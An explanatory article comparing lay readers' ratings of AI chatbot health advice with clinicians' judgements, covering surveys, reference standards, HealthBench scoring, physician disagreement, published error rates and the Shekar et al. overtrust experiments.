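# How laypeople judge health advice from AI chatbots, and how their ratings compare with clinical correctness

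## What is a lay rating of AI health advice, and what is it compared with?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot answer health questions in everyday language. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to continue whatever a user types. A user who describes a symptom, such as a cough that started yesterday, gets several paragraphs within seconds on possible causes and what to do about them. The user then has to decide how much of the reply to believe. Most people ask because they don't know what is wrong with them, so they are judging advice on a subject they know little about.

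Researchers study this judgement by collecting scores from *lay raters*, people without medical training who score a health answer either as its real recipient or in the role of one. *Perceived accuracy* is how correct a reader believes the answer to be. *Clinical correctness* is whether the answer's content and advice are right, according to qualified clinicians or a confirmed diagnosis. Any study that compares the two needs a *reference standard*, the verdict it treats as the truth, which may come from one doctor, a panel or a laboratory test. An answer can have high perceived accuracy and still be wrong by the reference standard, and researchers who study lay ratings are largely trying to find out how often that happens and why.

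### Who asks, and about what

The largest counts come from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Its *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (January 2026) reports that healthcare accounts for more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages worldwide and that over 40 million people ask about it every day. OpenAI's weekly figure was more than 230 million people in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) and more than 300 million in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (July 2026). The difference between the weekly figures is a poor measure of growth, because neither announcement explains the counting method and the June figure covers "health and wellness" while the July one covers "health-related questions".

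*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports an independent survey of 3,488 US adults, conducted in June 2026 by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. It found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, 22% to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis, 20% to understand lab results, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Among people who use chatbots for any purpose, half ask about the cause of symptoms, according to the question-by-question results (Pew Research Center, 2026). The 15% who want help deciding whether to see a doctor are asking for what clinicians call a *disposition*, meaning the recommended level of care, such as self-care, a routine appointment or an ambulance.

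In logs of real conversations, the share of health questions that are about symptoms varies widely. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) sorted ChatGPT conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found that between 5.4% (Pakistan) and 11.6% (Brazil) were about health. Only 15% to 18% of those were symptom questions. General health information was the biggest category in all four countries, although some people probably phrase a personal worry as a general question. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) analysed 1,192 messages that patients sent to a chatbot across 956 visits, and found that two-thirds were about symptoms. The setting probably explains much of the difference, since people use ChatGPT for many purposes, while the users in the second study were already patients.

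In the June survey by Kikuchi and colleagues, 47% of those who use chatbots for health called the information extremely or very helpful, 48% called it somewhat helpful, and 5% found it of little or no help. Healthcare Dive reports on an earlier Pew poll of more than 5,000 adults, from autumn 2025, in which only 18% rated health chatbots extremely or very accurate, while nearly half found them very convenient. The two polls differ in date and wording, so their figures can't be compared directly, but they suggest that people can find an answer helpful without being sure that it is correct.

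Often nobody but the user checks a chatbot's answer. *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases* (Blease, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 115 patients and parents, of whom 78.3% had not discussed AI-generated information with a clinician. But 52 of the 115 had never used such a tool. Of the 63 who had, at least 38 (60%) had not discussed the information with a clinician. The sample was small, highly educated and recruited through patient organisations. Still, these people had good reason to see doctors regularly, and 28 had used AI to suggest possible diagnoses.

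### The questions for lay raters

A person can rate chatbots in general or rate one particular answer. The Pew figures are ratings of chatbots in general, and so are those in *Laypeople's Use of and Attitudes Toward Large Language Models and Search Engines*, by Mendel, Singh and colleagues. In February 2024, they asked 281 Americans who used both chatbots and search engines for health questions to rate each on usefulness, relevance, ease of use and trustworthiness, on scales from 1 to 7. Participants rated search engines as more useful, but their trust in the two did not differ significantly. Most of them had used only ChatGPT, in versions that OpenAI has long since replaced, so the ranking may no longer hold. With any version, though, researchers cannot tell from a general trust rating of 5 out of 7 which answers that person would reject.

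To learn that, researchers have to put a specific text in front of the rater. The usual instrument is a *Likert scale*, a rating scale with ordered options, typically from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Four questions cover most of what a lay rater can report about a symptom answer:

- Is the answer accurate?
- Does it answer the question?
- Does it list the condition I suspect?
- Is the length right?

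Asking laypeople whether an answer is accurate measures perceived accuracy, and a rater can confidently give a 5 without checking any of the claims. Relevance, or whether the answer meets the question, is separate from accuracy. A reply about migraine can be correct but useless to someone who asked about a rash. Questions about length need careful wording, because a person who disagrees that "the length is right" may have found the answer too long or too short, and the average rating doesn't show which.

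In the item about a suspected condition, a *suspected diagnosis* is a condition that the user or a clinician already has in mind before reading the answer. The Washington Post's Geoffrey Fowler, in *Doctor warns ChatGPT’s medical advice swings from ‘perfect 10’ to ‘scary’*, quotes a ChatGPT user who felt tingling after eating a 50 mg cannabis gummy and wanted to know whether it was a heart attack or just anxiety. Those are two suspected diagnoses, and a doctor who read the same message might suspect a third, too much cannabis, since 50 mg is roughly two to five times a typical dose. Chatbots commonly reply to such questions with a *differential diagnosis*, a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, usually in order of likelihood. The user can scan the list for the condition they had in mind. If it is there, the item gets a high score, even if the condition is unlikely.

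### The questions for clinicians

Clinicians score some of the same qualities, often under the same names, and add others. For its June 2026 evaluation, OpenAI had one group of physicians write replies to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel reviewed 3,500 responses, comparing the physicians' replies with those of several models on accuracy, communication, completeness, instruction following and helpfulness for health decisions. The panel also recorded specific failures, such as not asking the user for missing context, not fitting the advice to local healthcare, and overlooking a *red flag*, a symptom or fact that points to a dangerous condition and calls for urgent care. It rated GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, above the older models and the physicians. OpenAI was testing its own product, but the evaluation shows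 what clinicians look for when they grade an answer.

Most of the clinical criteria concern accuracy, omissions, urgency and harm. Lay raters and clinicians both call an answer *complete* when it omits nothing it should contain, but lay raters tend to judge this by what they asked and clinicians by what the case requires.

For the article, Fowler gave twelve real ChatGPT chats, dating from June 2024 to July 2025, to Robert Wachter, the chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, who scored each out of 10. In one, a user wrote that a friend had fainted and that the only other symptom was upper abdominal pain, then asked what the diagnosis could be. ChatGPT listed possible causes, including ulcers, gallstones and a common kind of faint that pain can trigger. It urged the friend to seek medical attention immediately, then suggested considering the emergency room if the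 symptoms came back or got worse.

A lay rater answering the four questions would find little to mark down, because the reply addresses the question, lists several conditions, is a reasonable length and contains nothing that looks false. Wachter gave it a 6. He wanted to know how the friend was feeling now, whether they had passed out or only felt dizzy, and how bad the pain was, because fainting with abdominal pain can mean anything from dehydration to a life-threatening heart rhythm. ChatGPT's reply included none of these questions, so its list could not show whether the friend needed an ambulance or an appointment next week. Fowler put the same question to a newer version in mid-November. Wachter raised the score to 7 because the new reply said the friend should go straight to the emergency room, though it still didn't ask how the friend was doing.

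Across the twelve chats, Wachter gave four perfect 10s and four failing marks, and his scores averaged 6.5. He doubted that a layperson could tell a 10 from a 2. This is a testable hypothesis, but it is one physician's opinion, based on chats with models that OpenAI has since replaced. No layperson scored the chats for comparison.

### What a reader can see in the text

Some of these questions a layperson can settle by reading, and others take medical knowledge. Most are a mixture.

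| Question | What a layperson can observe | What takes medical knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Is it accurate? | Contradictions within the answer; mistakes about what the user typed | Whether the medical claims are true and fit this case |
| Does it answer the question? | Whether the reply addresses what the user asked | Whether the user should have asked something else |
| Is the suspected diagnosis listed? | Whether the name appears | Whether the condition belongs on the list, and how high |
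| Is the length right? | How long the answer is and how tiring to read | Which parts could go without loss |
| Is anything missing? | Whether each of the user's own questions gets a reply | Red flags and follow-up questions the user has never heard of |
| Is the urgency right? | Whether the answer recommends a level of care | Whether that level matches the danger |
| Could it do harm? | Very little | What would happen if the user followed the advice |

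Laypeople can misjudge even the observable items. A user who suspects a heart attack, for example, may not recognise "myocardial infarction" as the same thing. But careful reading can also reveal more than the table implies. The fainting chat advised getting help immediately but also considering the emergency room if things got worse, and a layperson can notice that contradiction without medical training. Omissions are much harder to notice. A reader can look up a false statement, but nothing in the text shows that a question about chest pain is missing. In the cannabis chat, Wachter thought the information about the drug was excellent and objected only that ChatGPT never mentioned how large the dose was. A user who did not know the usual dose could not have noticed that this warning was missing.

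Patients know some things that clinicians don't, such as whether they have already tried the remedy an answer recommends or whether they had the fever it assumes. A low lay rating for an answer that clinicians rate highly may reflect this knowledge, and a researcher who treats every disagreement as a lay error will lose that information.

### Own symptoms and written cases, answers and conversations

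People have this private knowledge only when they rate answers about themselves. Many experiments instead use a *vignette*, a short written case that participants judge in place of their own illness. Vignettes make comparison easier because the researcher knows the right answer in advance, can show the same text to hundreds of people, and can plant an error to see who catches it. However, the participants are not in pain or afraid, have no history with the illness, and have no suspected diagnosis unless the experimenter gives them one. Studies of real patients include all of these factors, but each answer typically has only one reader, and a confirmed diagnosis may come weeks later or never.

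Much real use falls between a patient asking about their own symptoms and a reader rating a vignette. A mother asking about her son's fever has a lot at stake, as a patient does, but she doesn't feel the symptoms herself. In the four-country logs, *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* classed only 46% to 64% of health conversations as about the user's own health. Axios' *Phones fuel more personal AI prompts* (2026) reports that roughly one in seven conversations on Microsoft's Copilot about symptoms or managing a condition was on behalf of someone else, often a child, an ageing parent or a partner. EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate for October 2026 of more than 40 million messages a week in the United States about another person's healthcare.

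Studies also differ in how much they show the rater. Although chatbots are built for conversation, 81.5% of the conversations in the logs behind *Directional AI Advice* consisted of one message and one reply. In those conversations, a rating of a single answer covers everything the chatbot told the patient. Some of these patients presumably had what they needed and others gave up, but the count doesn't distinguish between them.

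Longer conversations are harder to score because the result depends partly on what the user writes. Wachter's favourite reply in Fowler's set went to someone with a cough who had described their symptoms, severity and timeline. ChatGPT gave six possible conditions with rough probabilities and listed the changes that should prompt a call to a doctor. If the user had typed "bad cough, what is it?", the same model would have had far less information. When a vague description leads to a wrong diagnosis, a clinician has to decide whether to mark the reply against what the user typed or the illness the user actually has, while lay raters know only what the user typed.

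### Ten invented answers

There are several ways to compare lay raters' and clinicians' scores for the same answers, and they can lead to opposite conclusions. In an invented example, a chatbot gives ten answers, eight right and two wrong by the reference standard. Lay raters and clinicians score each answer for accuracy from 1 to 5.

| | Lay raters | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, eight right answers | 4.2 | 4.5 |
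| Mean score, two wrong answers | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| Mean score, all ten answers | 4.18 | 3.9 |
| Right minus wrong | 0.1 | 3.0 |

The *average level* is the mean over all ten. It is (8 × 4.2 + 2 × 4.1) / 10 = 4.18 for the lay raters and (8 × 4.5 + 2 × 1.5) / 10 = 3.9 for the clinicians. Readers of a study that reported only these two numbers could conclude that laypeople and clinicians broadly agree, with laypeople giving slightly higher ratings.

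The bottom row shows how wrong that would be. *Discrimination* is how far a rater scores correct answers above incorrect ones, whatever the average score. The clinicians separate the two kinds by 3.0 points and the lay raters by 0.1, so a patient who relied on the lay scores would have almost no warning that two of the ten answers were bad. Level and discrimination can also part company in the other direction. A group of suspicious lay raters who gave every right answer a 3 and every wrong one a 1 would have an average of 2.6, far below the clinicians, and yet their discrimination would be 2.0. They distrust everything, but they can tell which answers deserve it more. (A gap in points means something only relative to its scale, so 0.1 on a five-point scale is not the same as 0.1 on Wachter's ten-point one.)

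*Correlation across answers* is a third measure. It runs from −1 to 1 and shows whether the answers that one group scores higher also get higher scores from the other group. It ignores the average level, so subtracting a point from every lay score would not change it. It also ignores the absolute size of the gap between a group's scores. If lay raters gave every right answer exactly 4.2 and every wrong answer 4.1, while clinicians gave them 4.5 and 1.5, the correlation would be a perfect 1, even though no reader would notice the 0.1-point difference in the lay scores.

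Real scores also vary among the right answers and among the wrong ones. If the lay means were 3.8, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1, 4.3, 4.4, 4.5 and 4.6 for the eight right answers, and 3.8 and 4.4 for the two wrong ones, the group means would still be 4.2 and 4.1 and discrimination would still be 0.1. But the correlation with the clinicians would drop to about 0.14, and one of the wrong answers would outscore five of the right ones. The correlation drops because the variation within each group, which may come from tone, length or anything else readers respond to, is much larger than the difference between the groups.

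The average rating also depends on how many of the answers are wrong, which matters as chatbots improve. Suppose a newer model gets nine of the ten right, and both groups score right and wrong answers as before. The lay average becomes 4.19 and the clinical average 4.2, so the two groups appear to agree almost perfectly, although the lay raters are no better at spotting a wrong answer. With five right and five wrong, the averages would be 4.15 and 3.0. The lay raters' discrimination is 0.1 in all three cases, but for the newer model it is estimated from a single wrong answer, so a researcher who wants to measure it with any confidence has to find or write more wrong answers.

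## How is clinical correctness established, and how firm is it?

Researchers must decide which answers are wrong before they can tell whether lay raters missed the errors. They usually do this by asking clinicians to grade each answer, asking clinicians to write a marking scheme in advance, starting from a written case with an agreed diagnosis, or looking up what the patient turned out to have. All four methods depend on doctors' judgement at some point, and doctors who read the same answer often disagree.

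### Four kinds of reference standard

An expert panel is the most direct way to establish clinical correctness. Clinicians read an answer and score it, as Wachter did for Fowler's twelve chats, and they can mark down an error that nobody foresaw. But their time is expensive, so some studies show each answer to only one clinician. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) gave each of the 222 questions in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* to a single physician, because they preferred more questions to more opinions on each. With only one opinion per answer, it is hard to tell whether a low score reflects a bad answer or a strict physician.

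A *rubric* is a list of criteria that clinicians write in advance, such as whether a reply tells the user to call an ambulance. Other people or a program can then mark thousands of replies against it. But a rubric covers only what its writers thought of. Draelos and colleagues raise this objection to HealthBench, OpenAI's rubric-based test, in which a reply loses points for unsafe advice only if a clinician listed that advice beforehand. There are countless ways to give bad advice, so a rubric leaves most of them out.

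In vignette studies, researchers decide the correct diagnosis and level of care before anyone asks a chatbot about the case. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) used ten such cases with 1,298 participants. But a short description may not contain enough information to determine the correct answer. For *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), a clinician reviewed 16 replies to triage cases without seeing the agreed answers. In one case, the agreed answer was a definite level of care, but the clinician thought it appropriate to postpone the decision because the illness would take time to become clear.

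Timing was also a problem in a study of ChatGPT at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system. Girish Nadkarni, who co-wrote it, says in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the chatbot got textbook emergencies right but often overestimated or underestimated how long a patient could wait in scenarios with an element of time. Doctors would probably dispute the agreed answer in some of those scenarios too. OpenAI objected that the study did not represent how people actually use ChatGPT.

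Even a diagnosis taken from medical records depends on how someone reads them. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a blood cancer study, two annotators separately answered each question about a patient, and a senior haematologist settled their disagreements. The researchers dropped any question that both annotators, or the haematologist, declined to answer, which probably removed some of the hardest ones. The original diagnosis may also be open to dispute. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study of pathologists reading breast biopsies, in which concordance was 75.3% overall and 48% for borderline abnormal tissue.

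The final diagnosis can also be the wrong test of advice. A reply that sends someone with crushing chest pain to hospital is good advice even if the cause turns out to be heartburn, because nobody could have known that from the message.

For most chatbot answers, there is no record to look up. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors learned of his ChatGPT use only after days of treatment. They could not retrieve the conversation, so there is no record of the answer that led to the harm.

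### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025, and it has become a common benchmark for health chatbots. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped build it. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that the physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. The model being tested writes the next reply in each conversation, and another model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria the reply meets. The score is the sum of the points for those criteria, divided by the highest possible total.

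Suppose, in an invented example, that a parent asks what to do about a fever in a two-month-old baby, and that the physicians wrote four criteria:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says that a fever at this age needs emergency care | +10 |
| Asks for the temperature and other symptoms | +6 |
| Uses plain language | +4 |
| Recommends giving the baby water, which is dangerous at this age | −8 |

A perfect reply earns 20 points. A reply that recommends emergency care in plain language but asks no questions scores 14/20 = 0.70. If it also recommends water, it loses 8 points and scores (14 − 8)/20 = 0.30. Recommending an adult dose of a painkiller as well would not change the score, because no criterion mentions painkillers. Draelos and colleagues object to this gap. A longer list of criteria narrows it, and *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese counterpart, has 30 for every case.

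An average over thousands of conversations can also hide rare but serious failures. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* notes that the best models doubled their average HealthBench score within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower than their average and they remained unreliable in emergencies.

Using a model as the grader adds another source of error. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's decisions with physicians' using macro-F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to spotting met and unmet criteria. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, which *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) describes as close to the agreement between physicians. But *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study of five AI graders in which even the best one reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. Length can also influence automated grading, and *InclusionMed* (2026) reports length-adjusted scores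 for HealthBench Professional, a later version built on 525 cases from clinicians' own work.

### How often physicians disagree

To check the grader, OpenAI had physicians mark replies against 34 shared criteria, usually with two physicians per reply. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed the 60,896 resulting judgements by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases about whether a reply met a criterion.

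Agreement of 77.5% is weaker than it sounds, because physicians answered "met" 77% of the time. Two physicians answering at random at that rate would still agree in 0.77² + 0.23² = 65% of cases. Statisticians correct for this with *kappa*, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Here kappa is roughly (77.5 − 65)/(100 − 65), or 0.36.

The physicians disagreed most often on whether a reply had sought enough context (30.0%), and second most often on emergency referrals (25.8%). Wachter's criticism of the fainting chat was also about missing context.

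Borgohain and Mariathas found little evidence that physicians disagreed because a few were harsh markers or because medicine had no settled answer to the question. Differences in leniency between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements. A separate group of physicians had labelled some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Graders split in 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. They split in 28.0% of cases where the user had left out information or phrased the question ambiguously, so physicians seem to disagree more when each has to fill in missing facts. But these labels account for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and the cause of most of it is unknown. Some may be plain inconsistency, which can't be measured here because no physician graded the same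 reply twice.

*OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) reports a similar problem among cancer specialists. Two oncologists labelled 50 cases that already had reference labels. One matched all 50, so a check by that oncologist alone would have found no disagreement, but the other matched only 34 (kappa = 0.553). Missing clinical information accounted for 7 of the 16 disagreements.

Physicians can agree almost completely when the question is narrow enough. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians judged whether the model had given in to the patient's demands in 95 simulated emergency-care conversations, and they agreed with a kappa of 0.936. Safety is much less precisely defined. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a Nigerian study, clinicians agreed less on safety (kappa 0.44 to 0.50) than on the other qualities they rated, perhaps because they differ in how much risk they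 tolerate and how much cautionary wording they expect.

### What a second look finds

When reviewers disagree, another reviewer usually settles the disputed cases, a process called adjudication. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) tested how well this works on three chatbots' answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. They divided each answer into short sections. The first reviewers, a mix of medical professionals, students training for medical professions and AI researchers, marked the sections that contained errors. All the reviewers agreed on 1,339 sections, but they agreed that there was an error in only six of them.

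Cecil and Freedman then asked GPT-5 to search the same text for errors. They sent 834 sections, nearly all of them disputed, to medical experts and fact-checkers. Both groups judged that most of the sections contained an error. By either group's verdicts, an individual first reviewer had caught about one error in five. Many of the missed errors were serious, and on first reading the medical experts found major errors in 35% of the sections.

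How accurate GPT-5 appeared depended heavily on the reference standard. When Cecil and Freedman used only the sections on which the first reviewers had agreed, 2% of the errors that GPT-5 reported counted as real, compared with 90% when they added the adjudicators' verdicts. The second figure is somewhat inflated because GPT-5 had helped choose the sections that the adjudicators saw, but a researcher with only the first reviewers' labels would have dismissed GPT-5 as useless.

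The adjudicators' verdicts were also uncertain. When two medical experts reviewed the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, and two fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. These were mostly disputed sections, so agreement on ordinary text might be higher. In 12% of their first judgements, the medical experts said they needed to do more research. They also read the earlier reviewers' and GPT-5's comments before giving a final verdict, and a persuasive but mistaken comment may have swayed some of them.

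The first reviewers had also scored each answer as a whole on a three-point scale, but these scores were only loosely related to the share of sections with errors (a correlation of −0.39). Most answers that had three or more sections and received the top overall score contained an error in at least one section. Panels that give each answer a single mark, as many do, may therefore pass answers that would fail a section-by-section check.

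To see whether other datasets have the same problem, Cecil and Freedman checked MedExpert, an existing collection of graded answers about pregnancy and mental health. They selected sections where GPT-5 reported an error but the original experts had marked none. Medical adjudicators agreed with GPT-5 on 78% of these sections. Some errors were trivial, such as a claim about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around the baby. Others could do harm, such as a claim about how much bleeding is normal after the test.

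### What panels have found

Published error rates for consumer chatbots come mostly from expert panels. *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition at Pennsylvania State University in autumn 2024, in which 34 participants put 212 real or imagined health queries to four models. Nine board-certified physicians graded the replies, with one physician grading each reply. Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT* gives the result as "nearly 76% accurate".

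The 76% accuracy figure depends heavily on the cut-off. The physicians scored validity from 0 to 5, and a reply counted as accurate if it scored at least 3, which the scale defined as "average". Only 34% of replies scored 4 and 22% scored 5, so a cut-off of 4 would have lowered the figure to 56%. The queries were also an unusual sample. The organisers offered $1,000 for the entries with the highest harm ratings, as well as prizes for the best replies, so some participants had a reason to try to get harmful replies from the models.

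Draelos and colleagues used a stricter standard, under which physicians called an answer problematic if it fell below what a board-certified specialist would write. Between September and December 2024, they put their 222 questions to four chatbots and collected 888 answers. Depending on the chatbot, 21.6% to 43.2% of answers were problematic and 5% to 13.5% were unsafe. All the questions asked for advice on diagnosis or treatment, where a bad answer can do the most damage. One asked what to do if a child swallows a penny, and GPT-4o answered without checking that the object was a penny and not a button battery, which can kill. The physicians did not grade doctors' replies to the same questions, so these rates can't show whether a doctor would have done better.

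Two other studies used prompts designed to provoke bad answers. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, clinicians, students and engineers wrote 376 prompts for OpenAI's models, and medically trained reviewers assessed the replies. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes a test of five chatbots on subjects that attract misinformation, such as vaccines and stem cells. Two experts rated the replies, and HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) gives the exact rates.

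| Study | Tested | What counted as a fault | Share of answers at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mingole and colleagues | Autumn 2024 | Validity below 3 out of 5 | GPT-4o 15.4%; GPT-3.5 17.5%; Gemini 1.5 Pro 26.4%; Llama 3 8B 50.0% |
| Draelos and colleagues | September to December 2024 | Below a specialist's written reply | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 21.6%; Gemini 1.5 Flash 27.5%; GPT-4o 31.5%; Llama 3.1 (a few from 3.0) 43.2% |
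| *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* | Published 2025 | "Inappropriate" | GPT-4 16.0%; GPT-4 with internet access 17.8%; GPT-4o 20.4%; GPT-3.5 25.8% |
| HealthDay | February 2025 | Somewhat or highly problematic | 49.6% across Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok |

GPT-4o appears in three of the four rows, with rates of 15.4%, 20.4% and 31.5%. The first rate is based on only 26 answers, but differences in the questions and in the definition of a fault probably explain much of the variation. So it makes little sense to quote one error rate for a model without saying what the panel asked and what it counted as a fault.

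All of these models are now out of date. GPT-5.5 Instant beat the older models in OpenAI's June 2026 evaluation, which suggests that the 2024 rates overstate how often a current model goes wrong. However, the evaluation's ratings can't be converted into a percentage for the table. Newer models can also fail where older ones did not. In the red-teaming study, 21.5% of the replies that were appropriate from GPT-3.5 became inappropriate in later models.

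### Do physicians mark AI answers down?

A physician who knows that a chatbot wrote an answer may grade it differently. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public's questions. Each question had one answer from a doctor and one from GPT-3, a model that predates ChatGPT.

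Three physicians graded both sets of answers knowing which came from doctors and which from GPT-3. They rated the GPT-3 answers significantly lower on accuracy, completeness and strength. Six other physicians, who weren't told the source, each graded 75 answers from doctors and 75 from GPT-3. They rated the two about the same on all three measures.

Shekar and colleagues conclude that physicians are biased against answers they know to be from AI. That is plausible, but no physician took part in both conditions, so the gap may reflect differences between the two groups. General strictness can't explain it, because strict physicians would have marked the doctors' answers down too. But only three physicians knew the source, and one or two who disliked GPT-3's style might have produced much of the gap. Those three had also graded the AI answers in an earlier stage of the study. A firmer test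 would show the same answers to many physicians and assign the labels at random. Even if the bias is real, the experiment doesn't show which group was closer to the truth, since knowing the source might also make a physician check more carefully.

The possible bias matters because Shekar and colleagues used physicians' grades to choose the accurate and inaccurate AI answers they showed lay raters. The four physicians knew they were grading AI. They judged whether each answer was accurate, giving 3 points for "yes", 2 for "maybe" and 1 for "no". Answers totaling 10 or more counted as "high accuracy" and the rest as "low accuracy". An answer with one "yes" and three "maybes" would therefore count as low accuracy (3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 9), even though no physician had called it inaccurate.

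Labels like these can make lay raters look worse than they are. Suppose that 80 of 100 answers are right and 20 are wrong, and that lay raters give the right ones an average of 4.2 and the wrong ones 3.2, a discrimination of 1.0. If the panel mislabels a tenth of each kind, the answers it labels "right" are 72 right ones and 2 wrong ones, with an average lay score of 4.17. The answers it labels "wrong" are 18 wrong ones and 8 right ones, with an average of 3.51. The measured discrimination is then about 0.67, a third below the true value. Nearly all of the drop comes from the eight right answers labeled "wrong". If the panel had mislabeled only the two wrong answers, the measured discrimination would have been 0.98.

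## Do lay readers rate wrong answers lower than right ones?

Lay readers rate wrong answers only slightly lower than right ones, as far as researchers have measured. A proper test needs good and bad answers of known quality and lay readers who judge them without help, and few studies have both. *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2025) comes closest. For that study, a panel of four physicians sorted GPT-3's answers to 150 HealthTap questions into "high accuracy" and "low accuracy". The 2024 preprint describes three experiments in which laypeople read those answers.

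### Three experiments with GPT-3's answers

Shekar and colleagues used the physicians' verdicts to sort the answers into a high-accuracy group of 84 and a low-accuracy group of 66. They took 30 from each group, added 30 answers that doctors had written on HealthTap, and recruited about 100 people online for each experiment. Every participant read ten questions picked at random from this pool, each with one answer.

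In experiment 1, 98 participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% of the time for doctors' answers, 53% for high-accuracy AI answers and 50% for low-accuracy ones, which is about the rate expected by chance. They didn't seem to realise this, as their average confidence was between about 3.8 and 4.0 out of 5 whether they had guessed right or wrong.

In experiment 2, 96 participants rated the answers without knowing who had written them. They marked each response as valid or not, and scored the other items from 1 to 5.

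| Experiment 2 | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share judged valid | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Trustworthy | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Would search for more information | 3.65 | 3.88 | 3.94 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.42 |

In Shekar and colleagues' study, participants rated low-accuracy AI answers lower than high-accuracy ones, by 8 percentage points for validity, 0.20 points for trust and 0.26 points for completeness. They still accepted 87% of the low-accuracy answers as valid, and on average they leaned towards following them. Shekar and colleagues conclude that people overtrust inaccurate AI advice, because participants rated it about as highly as doctors' advice. But that comparison doesn't show whether readers can tell a good AI answer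 from a bad one, which depends on the difference between their ratings of the two.

None of the items asked directly about accuracy. The item "Is this a valid response?" came closest, but some participants may have said yes simply because the reply addressed the question.

### How much the gap is worth

Shekar and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between readers' ratings of high- and low-accuracy answers. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if readers treated both kinds of answer alike, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. The p-values were 0.12 for validity, 0.16 for trust and 0.18 for completeness. These values are corrected for making three comparisons on each measure, and without the correction the p-value for validity would have been about 0.06.

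The difference in trust was not statistically significant, but a real difference may still exist. Calculating from the published p-values, we estimate that the true gap could plausibly be anything from about zero to nearly half a point. Lay readers may therefore have a modest ability to tell these answers apart, or almost none.

Even if the gap in validity is real, it would be of little use to a patient. Suppose one reader judged all 150 GPT-3 answers and rejected them at the rates in experiment 2, 5% for high-accuracy answers and 13% for low-accuracy ones. The reader would reject about 4 of the 84 high-accuracy answers and 9 of the 66 low-accuracy ones. About two-thirds of the rejected answers would be low-accuracy, so a patient would have reason to take a rejection seriously. But 42% of the 137 accepted answers would also be low-accuracy, compared with 44% of all 150, so a patient would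 learn almost nothing about an answer's quality from a lay reader's acceptance of it.

### How bad the "low accuracy" answers were

Lay readers may have struggled to separate the two groups of answers partly because the groups were not very different. Three "maybe" verdicts could make an answer "low accuracy", and the physicians' instructions defined "maybe" as information that is "up for debate" or very dependent on the situation. One physician changing a verdict from "yes" to "maybe" could therefore move an answer from one group to the other.

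Shekar and colleagues report lay ratings only for the two groups as a whole. Comparing answers that all four physicians called accurate with answers that several called inaccurate would have been a clearer test, and might well have shown a larger gap in ratings. The experiment therefore probably understates how well laypeople can spot a plain error, though not necessarily by much.

The paper also describes the low-accuracy advice as "potentially harmful", although the physicians graded the answers for accuracy, completeness and how definite they were, not for harm. It claims that readers would "incorrectly seek unnecessary medical attention", but nobody judged whether the person in each question needed a doctor, and readers' intention to see one did not differ significantly between the three kinds of answer (p = 0.26).

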